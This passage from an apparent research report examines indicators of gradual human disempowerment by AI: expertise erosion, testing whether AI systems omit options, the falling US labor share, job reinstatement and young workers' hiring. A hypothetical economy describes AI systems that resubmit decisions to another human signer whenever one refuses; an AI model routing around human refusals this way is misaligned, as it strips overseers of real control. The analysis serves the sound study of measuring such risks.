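where *E* is time spent on education, *W* is time spent on routine work, and *P* is time spent on simulated practice, which counts for less the less realistic it is (σ runs from 0 to 1). The number γ sets how much theory matters relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning and *d* is the share of expertise that disappears each year. Because education and practice multiply each other, more schooling can't fully replace lost practice.

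Catalini and colleagues don't estimate these numbers, but invented values can illustrate the timing. Suppose γ is 0.3, expertise is lost at 5% a year, and routine work suddenly falls by three quarters with no simulation to replace it. The stock of expertise eventually falls to 38% of its old level, but it is still at 86% after five years and 76% after ten. Tests of current staff would look reassuring for a long time, while entry-level hiring would drop at once. Hiring is therefore the leading indicator here, although it doesn't measure who decides today.

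Checking also becomes more expensive. In the model, the cost of verifying a piece of work is the expert's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to show, divided by her expertise. A mistake in code may show in milliseconds, when the program fails to compile, while a bad investment can take years to show. Losing experts therefore matters most in fields where mistakes take long to appear. The experts who remain speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. The paper calls this the Codifier's Curse. Firms could use AI to check AI, but similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes.

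The argument depends on routine work being hard to replace as training. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result supports this, but other evidence points the other way. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication with AI feedback and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is roughly what Catalini and colleagues hope simulated practice could do. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, though the study covered only six people. Scarce experts would also earn higher wages, which should encourage more people to train. But a firm that pays to train a junior may lose her to a competitor, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

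Hiring figures can also make the situation look better than it is. A junior employee whose job is to approve AI output counts as an entry-level hire but gets little of the practice she needs according to the model.

### Finding the options a system left out

People can have the skill, staff and legal power to take back a decision and still not do so, because they don't know a better option exists. Testing for agenda control means looking for the options a system didn't show.

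Suppose a city asks an AI system for possible clinic sites and gets 12. A separate team searches without the system and finds 10, of which 6 are also on the system's list. The system found 6 of the team's 10, so its 12 sites are probably about 60% of the suitable ones, which suggests that there are about 20 in all. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the team uses a chatbot built on the same model, the lists will overlap more and the system will look more thorough than it is.

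Omissions matter only if someone would have chosen the missing options. To test this, the city could give its planners the system's list for half of its decisions and the combined list for the other half, without saying who found each option. In the clinic example, 4 of the 16 sites on the combined list come only from the team, so planners choosing at random would pick one of those 4 in 25% of decisions. If planners actually pick them that often, the system is leaving out options as good as those it shows, and it changes the outcome about one time in four. If they pick them in only 2% of decisions, the system is mostly leaving out poor sites, as a shortlist should.

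It is easier to measure how often people choose something outside the list in ordinary work. A high rate shows that they can still find alternatives. A low rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the list may be excellent or people may have stopped looking. Asking planners to name one reasonable option that the system didn't show would help distinguish the two.

Moon and Boudreaux call for evaluations of this kind but don't report any results. No organization appears to have published a test that compares the options its system offers with those from an independent search and also records choices outside the system's list. The independent search is easiest to run now, while some people still know how to look for a clinic site without using the system.

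## The labor share of income

The labor share of income comes out every quarter, while nobody publishes regular figures on whether people could take decisions back. The labor share drifts toward zero in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of relative disempowerment. In the United States it is now at or near its lowest level since the official series began in 1947. But most of the fall came before current AI systems existed, and economists disagree about how much of it is real.

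### What the official series counts

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), calculates the labor share by dividing workers' compensation, including benefits, by output. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and the value of living in a home one owns. Public school teachers, for example, aren't covered, although news reports often call the figure a share of national income.

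Self-employed people make the labor share harder to calculate. A plumber who owns her business gets a single income for her work, her van and her customer list, and BLS can't observe how much of it is for the work. It therefore assumes that business owners earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector.

Suppose employees in a tiny economy work 90 hours at $40 an hour, owners work 10 hours and take home $1,000, and companies make $2,400 in profit. The BLS method counts $400 of the owners' income as labor income and $600 as capital income. The labor share is then $4,000 out of $7,000, or 57%. It would be 66% if all the owners' income counted as labor income and 51% if none did.

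### The fall since 2000

| Quarter | Labor share, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| End of 1960 (peak) | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | about 64% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (preliminary) | 53.0% |

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the peak and the figure for early 2026. BLS first put the second quarter at 52.9% and then revised it to 52.8%. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the November release put the third quarter at 53.0%, also the lowest since 1947. The third quarter can't be the lowest if the second was 52.8%, so BLS has probably revised the second quarter again, this time upward. A change of a few tenths of a percentage point therefore doesn't mean much.

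The second-quarter drop of almost a point looks more serious, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason. The labor share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. On the August estimates, expressed as annual rates, hourly pay rose 2.7%, productivity rose 1.4% and the prices of the sector's output rose 7.0%. Pay fell behind by 5.7 percentage points a year, or about 1.4% in one quarter, enough to lower the share from 53.7% to 52.9%.

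Productivity growth was 1.4%, below the long-run average of 2.1%. It would be high if AI were letting companies produce far more per worker. Prices explain most of the drop in labor's share. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) describes oil-driven inflation that spring and summer, which may have raised oil producers' income faster than wages. High prices for AI chips could have had a similar effect, so AI may still have contributed.

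International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. This measure includes government but counts none of the self-employed's income as labor income, which lowers the share. Such differences probably explain much of the gap between these figures and the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

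### How much of the fall is measurement

**Self-employment.** Suppose the owners' income in the tiny economy doubles to $2,000 while everything else stays the same. BLS would still count only $400 of it as labor income, so the labor share would fall from 57% to 50%, even if the owners earned the extra money through skill. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) estimated that the method of dividing self-employment income produced about a third of the decline in the published series over the previous 25 years.

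Tax law adds to the problem. A 1986 reform gave many American doctors, lawyers and other business owners reason to organize their firms so that they received their pay as profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labor share between 1978 and 2017 to this change.

The BLS series divides labor compensation by gross output, which includes depreciation, the part of output that only replaces worn-out equipment and that nobody can spend. If output is 100, workers get 60 and depreciation is 10, the gross labor share is 60% and the net share, which excludes depreciation, is 67%. If workers later get 57 and depreciation is 15, the gross share falls by three points but the net share stays at 67%. *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* (Bridgman 2018) found a smaller US decline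 after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. The correction may become more important because the chips in AI data centers last only a few years.

**Housing.** National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, and count that rent as capital income. When housing gets more expensive, the labor share of the whole economy falls even if no employer has changed anyone's pay. Rognlie (2015) found in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* that housing accounts for the entire long-run rise in capital's net share in large developed economies since 1948. Housing explains little of the decline in the BLS series, which excludes owner-occupied homes, but it does affect the 49.6% figure.

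**Software and research.** US statisticians used to treat software and research as running costs, like electricity. Since 1999 they have gradually reclassified both as investment. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to its researchers. Under the old rule, its labor share was 60%. Under the new one, the research also counts as a $10 asset, so output is $110 and the labor share is about 55%. Everyone's pay is the same under both rules, but the larger the portion of wages that goes to researchers, the lower the labor share under the new one.

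Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this change in the accounts explains the entire decline in the US labor share. Their argument depends on who receives the income from software and research. The accounts assign all of it to capital. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution (2019), they call this assumption arbitrary and extreme, since some of the income may go to the people who create the software. According to Equitable Growth's *Intellectual property and the decline of the U.S. labor share*, an early version of the paper also put the start of the decline just after the Second World War, much earlier than the usual date.

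The new rule is defensible, because a company that owns valuable software does own an asset, and its shareholders do get income from it. So Koh and colleagues have shown that the size of workers' loss depends on an accounting choice, but not that workers lost nothing. Their data end in 2018, so they can't explain later changes. As AI companies spend more on developing models, this rule could push the labor share down further even if no decisions move from people to machines.

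These estimates can't be added together, because they cover different series and periods and would sum to more than 100%. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarizes a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjustment. That seems the safest reading. A narrower series for nonfinancial corporations, which excludes both the self-employed and homeowners, fell by only 0.7%, or less than half a percentage point, in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026).

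### Other countries

If technology were the main cause, the labor share should have fallen in most countries that use it. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the share had fallen since the early 1980s in a large majority of the countries they studied. They attributed about half the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which encouraged companies to replace labor with capital.

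Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) dispute that the labor share has fallen worldwide in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*. Many countries' accounts include a lot of housing in the corporate sector, while American accounts include very little, and countries treat the self-employed differently. After Gutiérrez and Piton corrected for both, the labor share was roughly stable in most of the major economies they examined, with the United States as the main exception. German and French companies have the same computers and robots as American ones, so this result suggests that American institutions or markets explain a good part of the American fall.

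### Four rival explanations

Automation lowers the labor share when machines take over tasks that companies used to pay people to do, unless new tasks for people appear fast enough to make up for it. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of individual companies. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The labor share fell at those 598 companies. Their employment grew, but their competitors' employment shrank by more.

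Market concentration can lower the national share without any company changing how it treats its workers. Suppose a few very profitable companies pay 40% of their income to labor and all the others pay 70%. If the profitable ones grow from a quarter of the economy to half, the overall share falls from 62.5% to 55%. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that much of the American decline came from this kind of shift, and that the share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. But technology may have made the leading companies so large, so this explanation overlaps with automation.

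Trade best fits the timing of the fall in labor's share, because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs over the following decade. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin identified the offshoring of labor-intensive production as a leading explanation. But simple trade theory implies that labor's share should have risen in the countries that received the work, and Karabarbounis and Neiman found that it fell in China too.

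*The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) argues that workers lost bargaining power as unions weakened and shareholders became more demanding. Unions represented about a third of American private-sector workers in the 1950s, and now about 6% are members. The timing fits the hypothesis poorly, though, because most of that fall came before 2000, when the labor share was still close to its postwar level. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin considered the evidence on unions inconclusive.

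These explanations have very different implications for human agency. If American workers lost income to shareholders, foreign workers or a few dominant companies, power moved from some people to others, as it did when farm workers went into factories. Only automation involves machines directly, and people still decide what a welding robot welds.

### What analysts in 2026 say about AI

Generative AI can't have caused most of the decline. The labor share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least seven of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 had probably disappeared before ChatGPT was released. Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001.

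He also said that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, so AI may have played some part recently. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest figures largely predate AI and came from older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He said AI has so far mainly added to market concentration. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Daco thinks the labor share could fall below 50%.

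Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) is less definite. It notes that companies are producing more with almost the same number of hours, and gives early effects of AI as one possible reason, along with efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Phillips reports that JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found unusually high returns on capital, which rose around the pandemic. That timing fits explanations such as pricing power at least as well as it fits AI.

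Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, with signs that AI was substituting for younger employees in some sectors. In his speech, he described two possible futures. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become cheap and help small businesses. If a few of them come to dominate, more income would go to their owners and the labor share would keep falling. The second future would lower the labor share even if AI never made an important decision, because the decline would depend on who owns the technology.

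### From income to influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. By this argument, a falling labor share could still matter for agency if a lower share means that states and companies need people's work and wage taxes less, and if they give less attention to people they don't need.

The first premise conflates how much workers are paid with how much anyone needs them. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike from Maine to Texas. Their wages were a tiny part of national income, but they could close the ports, and after three days employers offered them a 62% raise over six years. The loss to an employer if everyone stopped work is therefore a better measure of dependence than the wage bill, though it is much harder to obtain.

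Taxes link the labor share more directly to governments' dependence on workers. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* points out that governments lose revenue when the share falls, because they tax capital more lightly than labor. Suppose a government takes 30% of labor income and 20% of capital income. When the labor share was 64%, labor supplied 73% of its revenue. At 53%, labor supplies 63%, so this government still depends mainly on workers for revenue.

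Kuwait's government, by comparison, gets roughly nine tenths of its revenue from oil. For labor to supply only a tenth of revenue at the hypothetical tax rates, the labor share would have to fall to about 7%. At the average pace of decline since 2000, that would take more than a century. AI could speed up the decline a great deal, but the labor share is still far above 7%.

#### States that live on resource revenue

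Oil states are the obvious test of the second premise. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences. But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income rose.

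Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm appears mainly after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments later nationalized their oil industries and began collecting the money themselves. If that is right, it supports the argument from dependence, because the harm depends on whether the state can pay its bills without its citizens.

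Two studies of taxation test the mechanism more closely. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, describes an experiment in a large Congolese city, where the government tried to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighborhoods. People in those neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely than people elsewhere in the city to attend a town hall meeting or send in an evaluation of the government. This shows that taxed citizens demand more from the government, but not that they get it. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, found that Brazilian municipalities that raised more local tax improved their schools' infrastructure, while those that received larger grants did not. So governments do seem to treat tax money differently from money from other sources.

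#### Pensioners

Retired people are a counterexample to any simple version of the argument that people lose political influence when their labor is no longer needed. They earn no wages and few employers need them, yet politicians work hard to please them. In the United States, about three quarters of citizens over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. Since 2011 the British state pension has normally risen each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%, a guarantee that few groups of workers have.

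However, pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work might lack. They own houses, have savings and pay tax on what they spend. Many believe they paid for their pensions, and workers tend to agree because they expect to retire too. Most importantly, pensioners vote in a system that still needs many other people to run it, including the officials who count the votes and the police, who would have to go along with any attempt to ignore the result.

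Greece shows what can happen when a government needs outside money more than its voters' approval. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum. About a week later, with the banks running out of cash, the government accepted a new agreement that included further pension cuts. Pensioners had as many votes as before, but the government needed the creditors' money to keep the banks open.

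The evidence gives the second premise moderate support. Dependence seems to matter a lot where institutions are weak, and less where people can already remove a government by voting. If labor income fell in the United States and Europe, both would start with working elections, which most oil states never had. The pensioners' case suggests that elections can protect people who earn nothing, at least while they are a minority.

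### Two invented economies

The labor share can also move in the wrong direction for an indicator of agency. In the first hypothetical economy, robots take over most farming, transport and construction. Residents own the robot companies in equal shares through a public fund. Managers choose what to build, and elected councils decide where. Last year, one town removed robots from its care homes after residents voted to do so.

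In the second economy, AI systems set budgets, approve loans and draft laws. A statute requires a qualified person to sign every decision and limits how many each person may sign in a day, so employers hire many signers. Hardly any ever refuse, and when one does, the system resubmits the decision to someone else.

| | First economy | Second economy |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share ten years ago | 60% | 60% |
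| Labor share now | 35% | 60% |
| Major decisions in which a human chose the outcome | 95% | 5% |
| Machine decisions that people reversed last year | 400 | 0 |

A warning level of 50% would give a false alarm in the first economy and no alarm in the second.

People who only sign could receive 60% of national income for as long as the statute lasts. When machines make everything else cheap, money tends to go to whatever is still scarce, and in this economy the law makes signatures scarce. Real economies already have weaker versions of this law, since licensing and liability rules require human signatures on many medical, financial and legal documents. But employers would lobby to repeal the statute, and if they succeeded, the labor share would collapse years after people had stopped deciding anything.

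### Does it lead or lag?

The labor share almost certainly lags the loss of human control over decisions inside companies and public agencies. A company can hand the choice of suppliers to an AI system in an afternoon but keep its purchasing staff on the payroll for months or years. Contracts, severance pay and the need to hold someone responsible delay the effect on wages. In the model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages even rise before they collapse.

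The labor share could be an early indicator of citizens losing political influence. If governments listen to citizens because they depend on their work and taxes, that dependence would weaken first, and governments would stop listening only later, because elections and courts take time to decay. A steep fall in the labor share would then give some warning. But the American share has already fallen by eleven points for other reasons, so the early part of a fall caused by AI would look like a continuation of that decline.

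A more useful version of this indicator would compare the labor share in industries that have handed many decisions to AI with the share in similar industries that haven't, measured net of depreciation and excluding the self-employed. If the share fell much faster in the first group, AI would be a more likely cause than oil prices or trade, though someone would still have to check who was making the decisions. A national share below 40% would also be hard to explain by anything that has happened since 1947. But by the time the share fell that far, many organizations might no longer employ anyone who could take the work back from AI.

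## Whether displaced workers move into new work

Machines took over a lot of work in the twentieth century, yet labor's share of income never came close to zero. The usual explanation is that reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which humans have an advantage, offset the displacement. If reinstatement stopped, ordinary structural change would be a much weaker explanation for a falling labor share, so statistics that track reinstatement could provide a warning. However, these statistics cover jobs and pay, and don't show whether people who move into new jobs can make any decisions in them.

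### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimate how fast machines displaced labor in the United States and how fast new tasks brought it back. They start from the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor:

wage bill = Y × Σ vᵢsᵢ

Here Y is GDP, vᵢ is industry *i*'s share of it, and sᵢ is the labor share within that industry. They then split growth in the wage bill into five effects:

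growth = productivity + composition + substitution + reinstatement − displacement

The productivity effect is growth in output per person, which raises demand for labor if nothing else changes. The composition effect comes from shifts between industries that pay different shares of their income to workers. The substitution effect, which is small, is the response to changes in the relative cost of people and machines. Displacement and reinstatement change which tasks people do.

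In the simplest version of the model, tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do everything up to a point I, people do the rest, and the labor share is N − I. Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4, so the labor share is 60%. If automation pushes I up to 9.5, the labor share falls to 50%. If new tasks then push N up to 10.1, it returns to 60%, although some of the work people do is now different.

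| Effect on the US wage bill per person, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Composition and substitution (remainder) | about +0.1% | about +0.1% |
| Total growth | 2.5% | 1.33% |

Reinstatement offset almost all of the displacement in the first period but only half in the second, when the remaining displacement reduced labor demand by about 10% over thirty years. Anyone who treated a shortfall in reinstatement as a sign of lost human agency would therefore have concluded that agency was being lost before ChatGPT existed.

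Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labor share, not by counting tasks. They subtracted the part of each change that the costs of labor and machines could explain, then treated any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. This assumes competitive markets. If a few dominant companies raise their profits, their industry's labor share falls and the method records displacement, even if no machine took over any tasks.

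The method also shows only the net of displacement and reinstatement in each industry. If automation cuts an industry's labor demand by 3% and new tasks add 2%, the method shows displacement of 1% and no reinstatement. The estimates also come from labor shares, so they add little information for someone who already counts a falling labor share as a warning.

The split is more informative when an industry's history is known. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the labor share in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. In industry, it rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories created work for machinists, repairmen and clerks. Something similar could happen with AI, but the wages of people hired only to sign off on machine decisions would also count as reinstatement.

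### New job titles

A more direct approach is to count people in jobs that did not exist before. The US Census Bureau asks people what work they do, and its coders match the answers to an index of about 30,000 job titles. When an answer that fits no existing title keeps appearing, managers decide whether to add a new one. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index and dated each title by the edition in which it first appeared. They excluded titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer", which was added when "software developer" was already in the index.

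A specialty enters the index when it becomes common enough to list, which can be long after it began. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010, though restaurants had employed sommeliers for generations.

By this measure, about 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that an occupation's workers were spread evenly across its titles, so if 10 of 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of the workers as holding new titles.

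Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) could check that assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* because they had access to what people wrote on their survey forms. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, whereas assuming an even spread gives about one in three. The 60% is therefore probably too high as well, although the error may be smaller because older titles have had longer to attract workers.

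In 1950, 7.2% of workers held job titles introduced in the previous two decades, or 3.6% of the workforce per decade. For titles introduced since 1970, the figure is 3.7% per decade. Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison, since employment in new titles doesn't grow at a steady rate. Still, it gives no sign that new work had stopped appearing, even though Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate weaker reinstatement after 1987.

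Neither result covers the AI period properly, because the list of titles ends in 2018. Anyone whose job first appeared after that counts as doing older work. The Census Bureau also rarely removes old titles, so the index can't show which kinds of work have disappeared.

The 2024 paper links job titles to the text of patents and finds that new titles appeared where inventions improved what an occupation produced, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, but not where they replaced its tasks, such as automatic mail sorting. How much new work AI creates may therefore depend on whether it mostly improves what occupations produce or replaces their tasks.

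New jobs often go to people other than those who lost the old ones. In the recent data, workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new job titles and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold new titles than otherwise similar people who stopped after high school. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices. Since then, most of it has been in professional jobs or, for people without a college education, in low-paid services. If a 58-year-old clerk loses her job and a 25-year-old becomes a cybersecurity analyst, total employment can stay the same even though no displaced worker has moved into new work.

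SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% (roughly 38 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% (roughly 75 people) said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. These answers depend on workers knowing why an employer let them go. People who missed out on a job because an employer never advertised it wouldn't appear in either group.

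### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

Economists also track how quickly workers as a whole are shifting between occupations. The dissimilarity index compares the mix of occupations at two dates:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(later) − sᵢ(earlier)|

where sᵢ is occupation *i*'s share of employment. Halving the sum avoids counting each move twice, once in the occupation that shrinks and once in the one that grows. The result is the smallest share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix.

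Suppose an economy has 50 clerks, 30 drivers and 20 nurses, and 10 of the clerks lose their jobs to software. Those 10 might all become nurses or all stop working.

| Share of employment | Before | Ten clerks become nurses | Ten clerks stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 40% | 44.4% |
| Drivers | 30% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Nurses | 20% | 30% | 22.2% |
| Dissimilarity index | | 10% | 5.6% |

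The index is higher when the clerks find new work than when they don't, so a low value doesn't by itself show that displaced workers are doing well. The index would be zero even if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers.

The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, compared how fast the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how fast it changed when computers and the internet arrived. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by the same researchers, reports that the mix changed only marginally faster in the 33 months after the release than in the earlier periods. The faster change began before ChatGPT, which makes AI a less likely cause. The researchers also grouped jobs by exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up a lot. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady, and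 unemployed people did not increasingly come from exposed jobs.

That comparison ends in the summer of 2025, before AI agents could do a day's programming unaided, so it can't settle what is happening now. The measure is also deliberately broad, and the researchers say it would detect a large disruption but miss a small one. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers and a fifth of their jobs disappeared, the index would move by less than half a percentage point.

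The spread of computers and the internet is also a low bar for judging how much AI changes work. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers track the American occupational mix back to 1880 and find that it changed least from 1990 to 2017. It changed more in earlier decades, as farming fell from about half of all jobs to a few percent, and people still made the decisions afterwards. So AI could change the occupational mix much faster than in the internet years and still be within the range of ordinary structural change. AI could also take over decisions in every office in the country without affecting their measure of occupational change, as long as everyone's occupation stayed the same.

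### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6–9%.

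The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. It finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy, but employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed ones. The 19% measures the gap between the two groups, not the fall in employment. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at 89, a fall of 11%. The same gap was 15% in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

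The gap opened mostly because companies hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist with tasks, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

But other causes could produce much of the same pattern. Any hiring slowdown shows up first among the young, because everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years and employers have to hire others to replace them. An employer who hires a fifth fewer beginners will soon have about a fifth fewer workers of that age, without dismissing anyone, while the number of 45-year-olds barely changes.

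Higher interest rates are one possible explanation for the gap. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and account for occupations' exposure to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

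The 2025 version also compared workers within the same company, to remove shocks that hit whole firms, and still found a 16% relative decline for young, exposed workers. This evidence now looks weaker because, according to the Huxiu article, the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the revised analysis accounts for each company's overall hiring.

The revision lists other problems too. Controlling for education shrinks the gap, so part of it may reflect a worse market for graduates in general. Some of the divergence began before generative AI. The pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys, possibly because ADP's customers aren't typical employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive indicators, not causal estimates, which seems right.

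*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the national survey behind the official unemployment rate and found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. This held even relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. There was some sign that unemployment was related to whether an occupation allows remote work, which may be because employers find it harder to train beginners remotely or easier to hire abroad.

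*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, gives contrary evidence. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

These findings can all be true. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop is missing from the payrolls of software companies and earns less, but she isn't unemployed. The groups also differ in size. If the most exposed majors account for a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by half a point, which a national survey could easily miss.

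Evidence from France makes purely American explanations less likely. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Terminations have also fallen, and companies that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. Because fewer people are both entering and leaving these occupations, a count of employees shows almost none of the change.

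AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, though by how much is still very uncertain. There is less evidence on whether those beginners find other work, but many seem to, at lower pay. This is weak evidence about human decision-making, because most 23-year-olds in customer service made few important decisions. It is more relevant to whether the change can be reversed, because beginners become the experts who could take work back from machines. If an occupation permanently takes in 19% fewer beginners and careers last 40 years, after five years it will have only about 2% fewer workers than it otherwise would, but eventually it will have 19% fewer.

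### New jobs without decisions

Dixon's survey gave data labeler and AI compliance specialist as examples of jobs that did not exist before AI. A data labeler marks examples according to someone else's instructions, and no single label makes much difference. A compliance specialist may be able to stop a company from releasing a product, or may only fill in a form after the release. Both the survey and an index of job titles would count all of these people as having found new work.

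Pay doesn't separate loss of agency from ordinary structural change either. Autor and colleagues found that people in the newest job titles, those introduced from 2000 to 2018, earn about 5% more than similar workers in titles that existed by 1970. They attribute this to scarce expertise, but a job can need rare expertise and carry no authority. For example, a radiologist could be well paid to confirm AI readings but have no authority over the diagnosis, because a second AI system makes the final ruling whenever she disagrees.

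The same statistics can also accompany a gain in decision roles. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches one city at a time, and the number of local operators fell by 50–80% within a decade. Operators made few decisions about calls, because they connected whoever the caller asked for. Suppose 100 former operators had found new jobs, 60 of them checking machine output with no power to change it and 40 running care services. The number of decision roles would have risen from about zero to 40. If 100 insurance claims handlers made the same moves today, the number of decision roles would fall from 100 to 40. Employment and the number of people in new titles would be the same in both cases.

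Statisticians could tell these cases apart by classifying jobs according to what their holders have the power to change. No such classification seems to exist for new job titles, but it might look like this:

| Authority | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sets rules | Decide what a system may do, and revise it | Official who writes the criteria for an AI benefits system |
| Decides cases | Choose the outcome of a case | Doctor who picks a treatment after reading an AI suggestion |
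| Blocks | Stop an outcome without choosing another | Compliance specialist who can halt a release |
| Reports | Flag a problem for someone else to act on | Checker who sends errors to a review team |
| None | Complete the task without affecting the outcome | Signer whose refusals the system sends to a colleague |

Jobs in the first three rows are decision roles if the choices matter. A checker in the fourth row has real influence if their reports usually lead to corrections, but belongs in the bottom row if nobody reads them.

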